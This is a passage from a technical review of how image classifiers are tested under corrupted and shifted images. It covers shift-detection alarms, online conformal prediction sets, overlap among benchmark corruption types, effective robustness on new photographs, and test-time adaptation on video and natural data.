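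The order bet wins when entropies are generally higher or lower than on clean images. It misses changes that raise some entropies and lower others, leaving the average rank at 0.5. The dispersion bet wins when more ranks fall near the extremes, or near the middle, than on clean images. On simulated data whose standard deviation rose by half, the order bet, CCTM and the growing pool detected almost none of the changes within 1,000 observations, while the dispersion bet detected nearly all of them. Combining the two bets delays detection by a few images on CIFAR-10-C but protects against missing such changes.

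Because the trials pool all fifteen types, an alarm could reach 80% detection while missing three types completely. The streams are corrupted from the first image, so no alarm on them can be false. Kuang and Xia checked false alarms on unchanged simulated data, where the rate stayed below 5% for every method.

A longer stream cannot make up for too few reference images. It eventually reveals what corrupted entropies look like but provides no more clean ones. For a shift of μ standard deviations in normally distributed scores, Kuang and Xia prove that no alarm with a valid false-alarm guarantee for every distribution can have a detection probability above

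$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\,|\mu| - 1.645\big)$$

at α = 0.05, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 20 reference images and a shift of half a standard deviation, the limit is about 72%, however long the alarm runs.

### A shift after thousands of clean images

Real systems usually work normally for a long time before anything goes wrong, so Liu and colleagues put between 0 and 8,000 clean ImageNet images before the corrupted ones. The corruption started suddenly at severity 5, as in the CIFAR-10-C test. They used the entropy of a vision transformer's predictions as the score. The table gives the median delay, in images, over fifteen corruption types and ten random splits, with 1,000 reference images.

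| Alarm | No clean images first | 1,000 clean | 8,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting portfolio | 17 | 42 | 50.5 |
| CCTM | 67 | 84.5 | 244.5 |
| Growing comparison pool | 75 | 78 | 264 |
| Best bet, chosen in hindsight | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first column exaggerates the difference because the two older methods skip about 50 images before they start to bet. In the last column, that warm-up falls entirely within the clean phase, and the older methods still take about five times as long as the restarting portfolio.

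The restarting portfolio, the paper's own method, divides the starting wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible start of the shift. Each gambler bets nothing until its turn, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing on clean images. The shares must add up to 1, so the late ones are small. The gambler who starts at image 8,001 gets about a millionth of the total, which must grow by a factor of about 19 million to reach a wealth of 20. In the earlier example, where wealth grows by a factor of 1.3 per corrupted image, this takes 64 images. A gambler who had bet ε = 1 from the beginning would need about 1,390.

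The restarting portfolio's detection delay grows with the logarithm of the length of the clean period. Liu and colleagues prove that no alarm can achieve slower growth if it must limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Some corruptions remain much harder to detect than others. After 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 31 images for weather and 130.5 for digital damage.

The method still depends on a representative reference set, because it uses the same kind of correction as CCTM, which can be too small if the reference images are unusual. Allowing for this possibility raises the guaranteed limit on the overall false-alarm rate from 5% to 9.75% in the ImageNet-C settings, although the measured rates stayed below 5%.

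### Raising severity in steps

Neither the CIFAR-10-C test nor the ImageNet-C test shows how an alarm responds to slowly growing damage. Liu and colleagues did simulate slow drift, using normally distributed scores whose mean rose steadily after 4,000 unchanged observations. Multiplying their median delays by the speed of the drift gives the size of the shift when the restarting portfolio raised the alarm:

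| Rise per observation (standard deviations) | Median delay | Shift at the alarm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 88 | 1.3 |
| 0.03 | 60 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 47 | 2.4 |

The alarm takes longest to detect the slowest drift but catches it at the smallest shift, so delay alone is a misleading measure of performance. Their theory assumes that the scores follow one fixed distribution after the shift, so its limits on delay do not cover gradual drift.

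Bar and colleagues raised the severity of ImageNet-C images in steps, with 1,000 images at each level, and then lowered it again. POEM was more accurate than EATA on these streams. We can't infer from their accuracy whether a drift alarm would have gone off early, because a model can adapt well to a gradual change in severity either way.

A stepped test of an alarm on CIFAR-10-C could use each of the 10,000 test photographs only once, since repeats would break the independence that the false-alarm guarantees assume. For example, it could use 1,000 photographs as the reference, 3,000 for the clean phase and 1,200 at each of the five severities. For each corruption type, the results should include the delay before the alarm, and the severity and the classifier's accuracy when the alarm is raised. Running the same alarm on shuffled clean images would measure its false alarms.

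### Prediction sets that widen and narrow

As uncertainty grows, a classifier can output several candidate labels, such as "cat or dog", instead of raising an alarm. This prediction set covers an image if it contains the true label. Podkopaev and Ramdas built such sets for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, using a fixed rule designed to miss the true label on at most 10% of clean images. They treated a 5-point drop in coverage as harmful. Of the three fog severities they tested, only the strongest was consistently harmful. When they lowered the limit on misses to 5%, the sets became larger and the fog did less harm.

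Online conformal prediction adjusts the sets after each revealed label. Each candidate label gets a score, which is higher for less likely labels, and the set contains every label whose score is at most a threshold *s*. The basic update is

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - r),$$

where miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, *r* is the tolerated miss rate and η is the step size.

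With *r* = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Suppose the threshold is 0.82 and the scores are 0.60 for "cat", 0.85 for "dog" and 0.95 for "deer". The set then contains only "cat". If the true label is "dog", the threshold rises to 0.865, and an image with the same scores would get the set "cat or dog". Four hits in a row then lower the threshold to 0.845, which excludes "dog" again.

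If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the actual miss rate over *T* images and the tolerated one is at most

$$\frac{1 + \eta}{\eta\,T},$$

whatever happens to the images. With η = 0.05, this is 0.7 percentage points over 3,000 images but 21 points over 100, so the sets can fail badly for a while after a sudden shift. Coverage can also be right for a useless method. A program that names all the labels 90% of the time and none of them otherwise has exactly 90% coverage.

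*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces two methods for reducing the temporary failures. The first, SF-OGD, scales each step according to the size of past corrections. Bar and colleagues later adapted it to learn their bets. The second, SAOCP, runs several copies of SF-OGD with different start times and durations, and combines their thresholds based on how well each copy has done.

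They tested both methods with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and on a smaller version with 200 classes, aiming for 90% coverage. In one stream, the images alternated between clean and corrupted at severity 5. In the other, severity rose one level at a time from 0 to 5. Each stage had 500 images, so the rising stream had 3,000. They measured coverage over windows of 100 images to expose short failures.

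SAOCP and SF-OGD stayed closest to 90% coverage on both streams, and their advantage was clearest on the sudden one. On the rising stream, three competing adaptive methods fell behind mainly at the first step, from clean images to severity 1, which required the largest change in set size even though severity rose in equal steps. Coverage in each 100-image window also varies by chance, with a standard error of 3 percentage points when the true rate is 90%.

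Timans and colleagues point out that the prediction-set update and their own alarm both accumulate evidence from the difference between observed and tolerated loss. The alarm multiplies its wealth until that wealth reaches a limit, while the update adds up the differences to resize the next set. Both methods need labels, which may never be available for a traffic camera's images. An operator with labels should track set size as well as coverage, because coverage can stay near 90% while the sets grow towards all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

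## What the scores say about real shifts

A good score on CIFAR-10-C shows that a classifier can handle fifteen types of computer-generated image corruption. The evidence is mixed on whether such a classifier can also handle real rain, dirt or an ageing camera.

### The case for artificial damage

With artificial corruption, the tester knows exactly what changed. Each corrupted image has a clean original with the same label, so any drop in accuracy comes from the corruption. The tester can raise the severity in steps, and other laboratories can repeat the test on identical files. Making the test set also takes little work, since short programs produce the images and nobody has to label them.

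Natural test sets rarely change one factor at a time. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) complain that existing ones change the time, camera and location all at once. Even the size of a natural shift can be disputed. When researchers collected a new version of the ImageNet test set, called ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by 11 to 14%. A later analysis found biases in how the photographs were selected and, after correcting for these biases, estimated a drop of only 3.6%. This selection problem can't arise with the fog images in CIFAR-10-C, because they are made from the original CIFAR-10 test images.

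### Overlapping corruption types

An average over fifteen corruption types can count one skill several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained copies of a network on images with one kind of damage and tested them on others. Their robustness score divides accuracy on damaged images by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means that the damage did no harm. Training on one blur also protected against another:

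| Damage in training | Score under defocus blur | Score under zoom blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Zoom blur | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned such results into a single number for each pair of corruptions:

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

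Here *R* is the robustness score, the subscript names the test corruption, and the superscript names the model. Models *m*₁ and *m*₂ trained on corruptions 1 and 2, and "std" trained on clean images only. The result is 1 if training on either corruption helps against the other as much as training on that other corruption would, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. For the two blurs in the table,

$$O = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.94 - 0.80}{0.98 - 0.80} + \frac{0.89 - 0.61}{0.98 - 0.61}\right) \approx 0.77.$$

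Researchers found large overlaps among the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression in ImageNet-C. The noises, blurs and pixelation make up eight of the fifteen corruption types. Four networks known for their robustness lowered the mean corruption error by 10 to 22 points on these eight, but by only 5 to 10 on the other seven.

The same weighting affects results on CIFAR-10-C. TENT's gains in Guha Majumdar and Saha's test averaged about 13 points over the fifteen types. Counting noise (28 points) and blur (15) only once each, next to the four digital types (8 on average) and the four weather types (5), gives

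$$\frac{28 + 15 + 4 \times 8 + 4 \times 5}{10} = 9.5 \text{ points}.$$

This correction is rough because Laugros and colleagues measured overlap on larger images and through training, and gains from adaptation may overlap differently.

### Training images that resemble the test

Training on images that resemble a test corruption can also improve a network's score, even if the network never trains on the corruption itself. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) gives the example of motion blur. Overlaying shifted copies of a photograph creates an effect that looks like blur, and networks trained on such images did much better under motion blur than an ordinary network. Training on colour changes didn't help.

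To measure this resemblance, they recorded how an image alteration *t* changes a network's internal signals, averaged over 100 photographs, and called the result *f*(*t*). The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert,$$

where *a* runs over sampled training alterations and *c* over random versions of the corruption. They used the closest sample instead of the average because a network needs few similar examples. In one experiment, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

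They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For twelve of the fifteen corruption types, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so networks trained on closer images generally made fewer errors.

To test the same training methods on unfamiliar corruptions, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruption programs and chose the ten least similar to those in the original benchmark. They set the severities in the new benchmark, CIFAR-10-C-bar, so that an ordinarily trained network would make about as many errors as on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives errors in percent, and the last column shows how much of each method's improvement over ordinary training remained on the new corruptions.

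| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, beats AutoAugment on the original benchmark but loses to it on the new one. Only a third of its improvement carries over to the new benchmark, and that comes from one corruption type, blue noise, where it reduces error from 42.9% to 9.0%. Its average error on the other nine types is 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for ordinary training.

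In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues reported results on both benchmarks for the training methods described earlier. These are the gains in accuracy over their ordinary network, which scored 71.55% on CIFAR-10-C and 70.50% on CIFAR-10-C-bar:

| Training | Gain on CIFAR-10-C | Gain on CIFAR-10-C-bar | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | 1.3 | 7.9 | 78.37 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 3.1 | 9.8 | 80.29 |
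| Random erasing and noise | 13.5 | 10.9 | 81.39 |
| AugMix | 15.0 | 12.0 | 82.50 |
| TrivialAugment | 15.6 | 13.8 | 84.28 |
| TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise | 20.2 | 15.6 | 86.13 |

Adding noise to random erasing raises accuracy by 12 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 3 on CIFAR-10-C-bar, as expected from Mintun and colleagues' argument. But random erasing alone, and Mixup with CutMix, gain far more on CIFAR-10-C-bar than on CIFAR-10-C, so CIFAR-10-C can understate a method's value as well as overstate it. Siedel and colleagues' best model, which trained for longer, is 93.54% accurate on CIFAR-10-C and 88.4% accurate on CIFAR-10-C-bar. Its error rate is almost twice as high on the unfamiliar corruptions in CIFAR-10-C-bar, but still far below the ordinary network's.

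CIFAR-10-C-bar is also a fixed list of ten corruption types, some of which hide parts of the image, much as random erasing does. Researchers who repeatedly choose methods by their score on it will run into the same problem. Mintun and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the corruption types into a validation set and a test set that don't resemble each other. The original benchmark's four validation types are too similar to its test types to serve this purpose.

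### Newly collected photographs

Accuracy can also fall on uncorrupted images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) selected about 2,000 new photographs, now known as CIFAR-10.1, from the collection of tiny images behind CIFAR-10. They matched the original mix of search keywords, so that stealth bombers, for example, made up the same share of the airplanes. One researcher selected candidates and another checked them, and they removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier until the set was finished.

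All 30 classifiers did worse on the new photographs, usually by 4 to 10 points. A WideResNet-28-10 fell from 95.9% to 89.7%. The drop of 6.2 points is not much smaller than the 7.9 points that a network of the same design loses, on average, to corruption at severity 1. The ranking of the models barely changed, and a straight line described the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.62 \times \text{original accuracy} - 65.5.$$

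Such a line helps to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the standard and the shifted test set, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach. With Recht and colleagues' line as β, four of their models compare as follows:

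| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Line's prediction (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 86.0 | −0.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 89.8 | −0.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 with Cutout | 97.0 | 92.0 | 91.6 | +0.4 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 91.8 | +1.2 |

Cutout blanks out a square in each training image. It may help slightly on new photographs, but the test set has 2,000 of them, so each accuracy measured on it is uncertain by more than a percentage point.

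Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Several training methods gave substantial effective robustness to image corruptions, but this correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and accounted for about 6% of the variation between models. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

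They also warn that effective robustness alone can mislead. In a test that scores the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks scored on average 6.7 points higher than expected from their standard accuracy. But their standard accuracy was so low that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 still scored 8.5 points lower on this test than an ordinary one.

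Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that clean CIFAR-10 accuracy alone almost perfectly predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a test set of new photographs. Across 1,060 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, it explained 99.5% of the variation after both accuracies were rescaled. A corruption score can therefore add very little to that prediction. The wide range of models makes the fit look tighter than it would among similar networks, which are the ones a user would choose between.

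The fit was nearly as good for CIFAR-10-C fog (99.0%) but much weaker for Gaussian noise. Testing with noise therefore gives information that clean accuracy does not, but that information is of little use for CIFAR-10.1, whose photographs are not especially noisy.

Accuracy under some real shifts is much less predictable from clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital outside the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, or chance, to 95% at the new one. Strong data augmentation narrowed this range but didn't eliminate it.

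### Shifts on which the gains carry over

Hendrycks and colleagues tested more directly whether gains on artificial corruption carry over to real corruption, using 1,000 naturally blurred photographs from Flickr that covered 100 ImageNet classes. Every approach that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models, pretraining on more data and data augmentation, also helped on these photographs. They call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness".

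The blurred photographs support that description for blur, which accounts for four of the fifteen corruption types. The other tests show where it stops applying. The table gives a ResNet-50's error rates in percent. ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. For the shop-front tests, the network trained on Street View pictures taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system.

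| Test images | Ordinary training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 58.9 |
| Shop fronts, same conditions as in training | 27.2 | 26.6 |
| Shop fronts, older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Shop fronts, photographed in 2017 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| Shop fronts in France | 56.7 | 55.4 |

AugMix helps when textures change, as they do in ImageNet-R, but hardly at all with French shop fronts, which differ from the training images in architecture and design. Images from an older camera did little harm to accuracy even without AugMix.

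Mintun and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results with those of Taori and colleagues. Robustness to artificial damage should carry over to real images that look similarly damaged, but probably not to others. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so resistance to blur helps little there. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on real damage, but their distance measure could be used to compare each corruption program with a sample of real fog, snow or blur.

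### What the images leave out

CIFAR-10-C has no images of objects outside its ten classes. A classifier shown a bicycle would still have to choose one of the ten labels, and the benchmark doesn't test whether its confidence would drop or a detector would flag the image. The benchmark also has no label shift or concept shift. Sorting the stream by class makes the class frequencies vary from batch to batch, but they even out over the whole condition.

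The corruptions also leave the geometry of the scene almost unchanged. Laugros and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that ImageNet-C, whose fifteen corruption types CIFAR-10-C shares, has three noises and four blurs but no hidden objects, shifts or rotations. Their 2021 paper added two corruptions that overlap with none of the fifteen, a plain border around the image and a plain square placed at random. A network trained with DeepAugment, which distorts training images by disturbing the networks that process them, had a much lower corruption error than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, but a higher one with the border (60 against 53) and with the square (72 against 63).

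Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar gap in clothing photographs. When they changed the size, viewpoint, zoom or visible portion of the garments, a ResNet-50's score fell from 77.6 to 55.1 on average. With AugMix, the score fell from 80.4 to 57.3, a slightly larger drop.

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The program that adds fog to CIFAR-10-C images has no information about distance, so it may cover a car in the foreground as thickly as the hill behind it.

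The small size of the images makes severities hard to translate into camera settings. If software shrinks a 224 × 224 photo to 32 × 32 by averaging, each new pixel combines 49 original ones, which reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a seventh. Gaussian noise at severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C (σ = 0.10) would therefore correspond to σ = 0.70 in the original photo, ignoring clipping, and few cameras produce that much noise. Shrinking also removes thin scratches, distant pedestrians and small lettering, so a test at 32 × 32 cannot show whether the corruption would have kept a classifier from recognizing them.

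### Models trained on web images

For a network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, most of the fifteen corruptions are new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this is no longer true of models trained on huge collections of web pictures. They searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression damage. The FID distance from LAION-400M was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their new benchmark, LAION-C.

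LAION-C uses six distortions chosen because they are rare even on the web. For example, one rebuilds the photograph from small tiles of other pictures, one covers it with stickers, and one brightens and darkens it in a checkerboard pattern. With five strengths, 16 broad classes and 273 photographs per class, the set has

$$6 \times 5 \times 16 \times 273 = 131{,}040 \text{ images}.$$

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. The better models scored similarly on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C. To check whether the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on web images and trained it on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, so much of the difficulty came from the images being unfamiliar.

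Nineteen people also classified the images in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models did about as well as the best people on three of the distortions and much better on the other three, so exposure to common corruptions during training cannot fully explain why recent models are robust.

It is not a problem for users if a model was trained on the kinds of corruption it is tested on. A model trained on millions of blurred photographs may well handle images from a blurred camera, and its score on blur is useful evidence of that. The score is weaker evidence of how the model will handle corruptions absent from its training data. LAION-C tests this with corruptions such as mosaics of other pictures, but no camera produces those, so a good score on it is little evidence of how the model will handle fog. The same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10-C when the source model was pretrained on web-scale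 data, and a paper should then name that data next to the score.

### Drifting streams and camera footage

In a gradual CIFAR-10-C stream, the damage changes slowly but the content changes completely from one image to the next. A camera records the same truck for many frames in a row. Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025), in *ADVMEM*, imitated this by repeating images within each batch of a class-sorted CIFAR-10-C stream. The errors in percent were:

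| Method | Class-sorted stream | The same with repeated images |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Batch statistics | 75.4 | 78.7 |
| TENT | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| CoTTA | 75.5 | 89.1 |
| RoTTA | 27.6 | 66.8 |

RoTTA, the only one of these methods that worked on sorted classes, became much worse than no adaptation. Its class-balanced memory helps less when many of the stored images are duplicates.

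Repeating exact copies of an image is a harsher test than video, where the object moves and turns a little between frames. Alhuwaider and colleagues therefore also built a test from real video, with more than 220,000 pictures of about 23,000 tracked objects (roughly ten each) and artificial corruption added. When the stream showed a single frame of each object in random order, SHOT-IM, a method that favours confident but varied predictions, had the lowest error at 39.3%, compared with 62.4% for the source model and 53.4% for RoTTA. When all the frames of an object arrived together, SHOT-IM's error rose to nearly 95%, while RoTTA's was around 50%. The ranking of methods on shuffled images can therefore reverse on video.

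Damage in video also continues from one frame to the next. A scratch on the lens stays in the same place, and a snowflake moves across the picture. The CIFAR-10-C programs instead generate new noise, snow or frost for each photograph. For this reason, *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticizes video benchmarks that apply image corruptions frame by frame, and introduces twelve perturbations that account for the relation between frames.

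Several real conditions also change at once. At dusk the light fades, the sensor gets noisier, longer exposures add motion blur, headlights appear and there are fewer pedestrians. An image in CIFAR-10-C has one corruption type, and even CCC combines only two. The July 2026 survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* concludes that the field's reliance on artificial corruption limits what researchers know about realistic conditions, where gradual, sudden and cyclic changes mix. It recommends the driving data set SHIFT as a step forward and calls for tests with hundreds or thousands of shifts, since most evaluations have a few dozen at most.

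### Adaptation on natural data

Results suggest that adaptation may raise accuracy much less on naturally ordered data than on CIFAR-10-C. Kim and colleagues used two sets of wildlife-camera pictures, two of body-sensor recordings and one of tweets, all in their original order. Across fifteen combinations of model and data set, TENT raised accuracy by an average of 0.45 points, compared with 13.29 points in Guha Majumdar and Saha's test on CIFAR-10-C. Averaging predictions over altered copies of each input raised it by 1.31 points, and OATTA by 1.49.

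The comparison with CIFAR-10-C is loose because Kim and colleagues reset TENT every 100 inputs, which left it little time to adapt, and used more accurate source models. On shuffled streams that apparently came from CIFAR-10.1, their version of TENT made almost no difference (77.00% against 77.05%).

*Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests adaptation between different collections of human-action videos, because earlier video studies had mostly added artificial noise. Its method improves on previous ones by up to 3.81% on one collection and by up to 2.63% and 3.03% on two others. These gains are over other adaptation methods, so they don't show how much adaptation improves on an unadapted model.

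The obvious remedy is to test on both artificial and natural shifts, and some researchers already do. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which studies when an adapting model should request a label, tests on ImageNet-C as well as renditions, sketches and photographs selected for their difficulty. It treats the artificial and natural tests as complementary.

### Matching claims to tests

| Claim | Test that would support it |
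|---|---|
| The classifier withstands the fifteen corruption types | CIFAR-10-C, with results for every type and severity and a list of all training alterations |
| It withstands damage it has not met before | Corruptions unlike its training images, such as CIFAR-10-C-bar, or LAION-C for models trained on web pictures |
| It will work on new photographs of the same kind | Newly collected images, such as CIFAR-10.1 |
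| A training method adds robustness beyond better general accuracy | Effective robustness on several natural shifts, along with accuracy on the shifted images |
| It handles real blur, fog or snow | Labelled photographs with that damage, such as the blurred photographs from Flickr |
| It will work in another country or with another camera | Labelled photographs from there, changing one factor at a time where possible |
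| It copes with hidden, rotated or distant objects | Images that vary viewpoint, size and visibility at full resolution |
| Its confidence drops for unknown objects | Images from outside the ten classes |
| Adaptation helps on a live camera | Footage in its original order, with the unadapted model and plain batch statistics for comparison |
| An alarm gives useful warning of failure | Long labelled footage from the site with both harmful and harmless changes, scored for false alarms, delay and accuracy at the time of the alarm |
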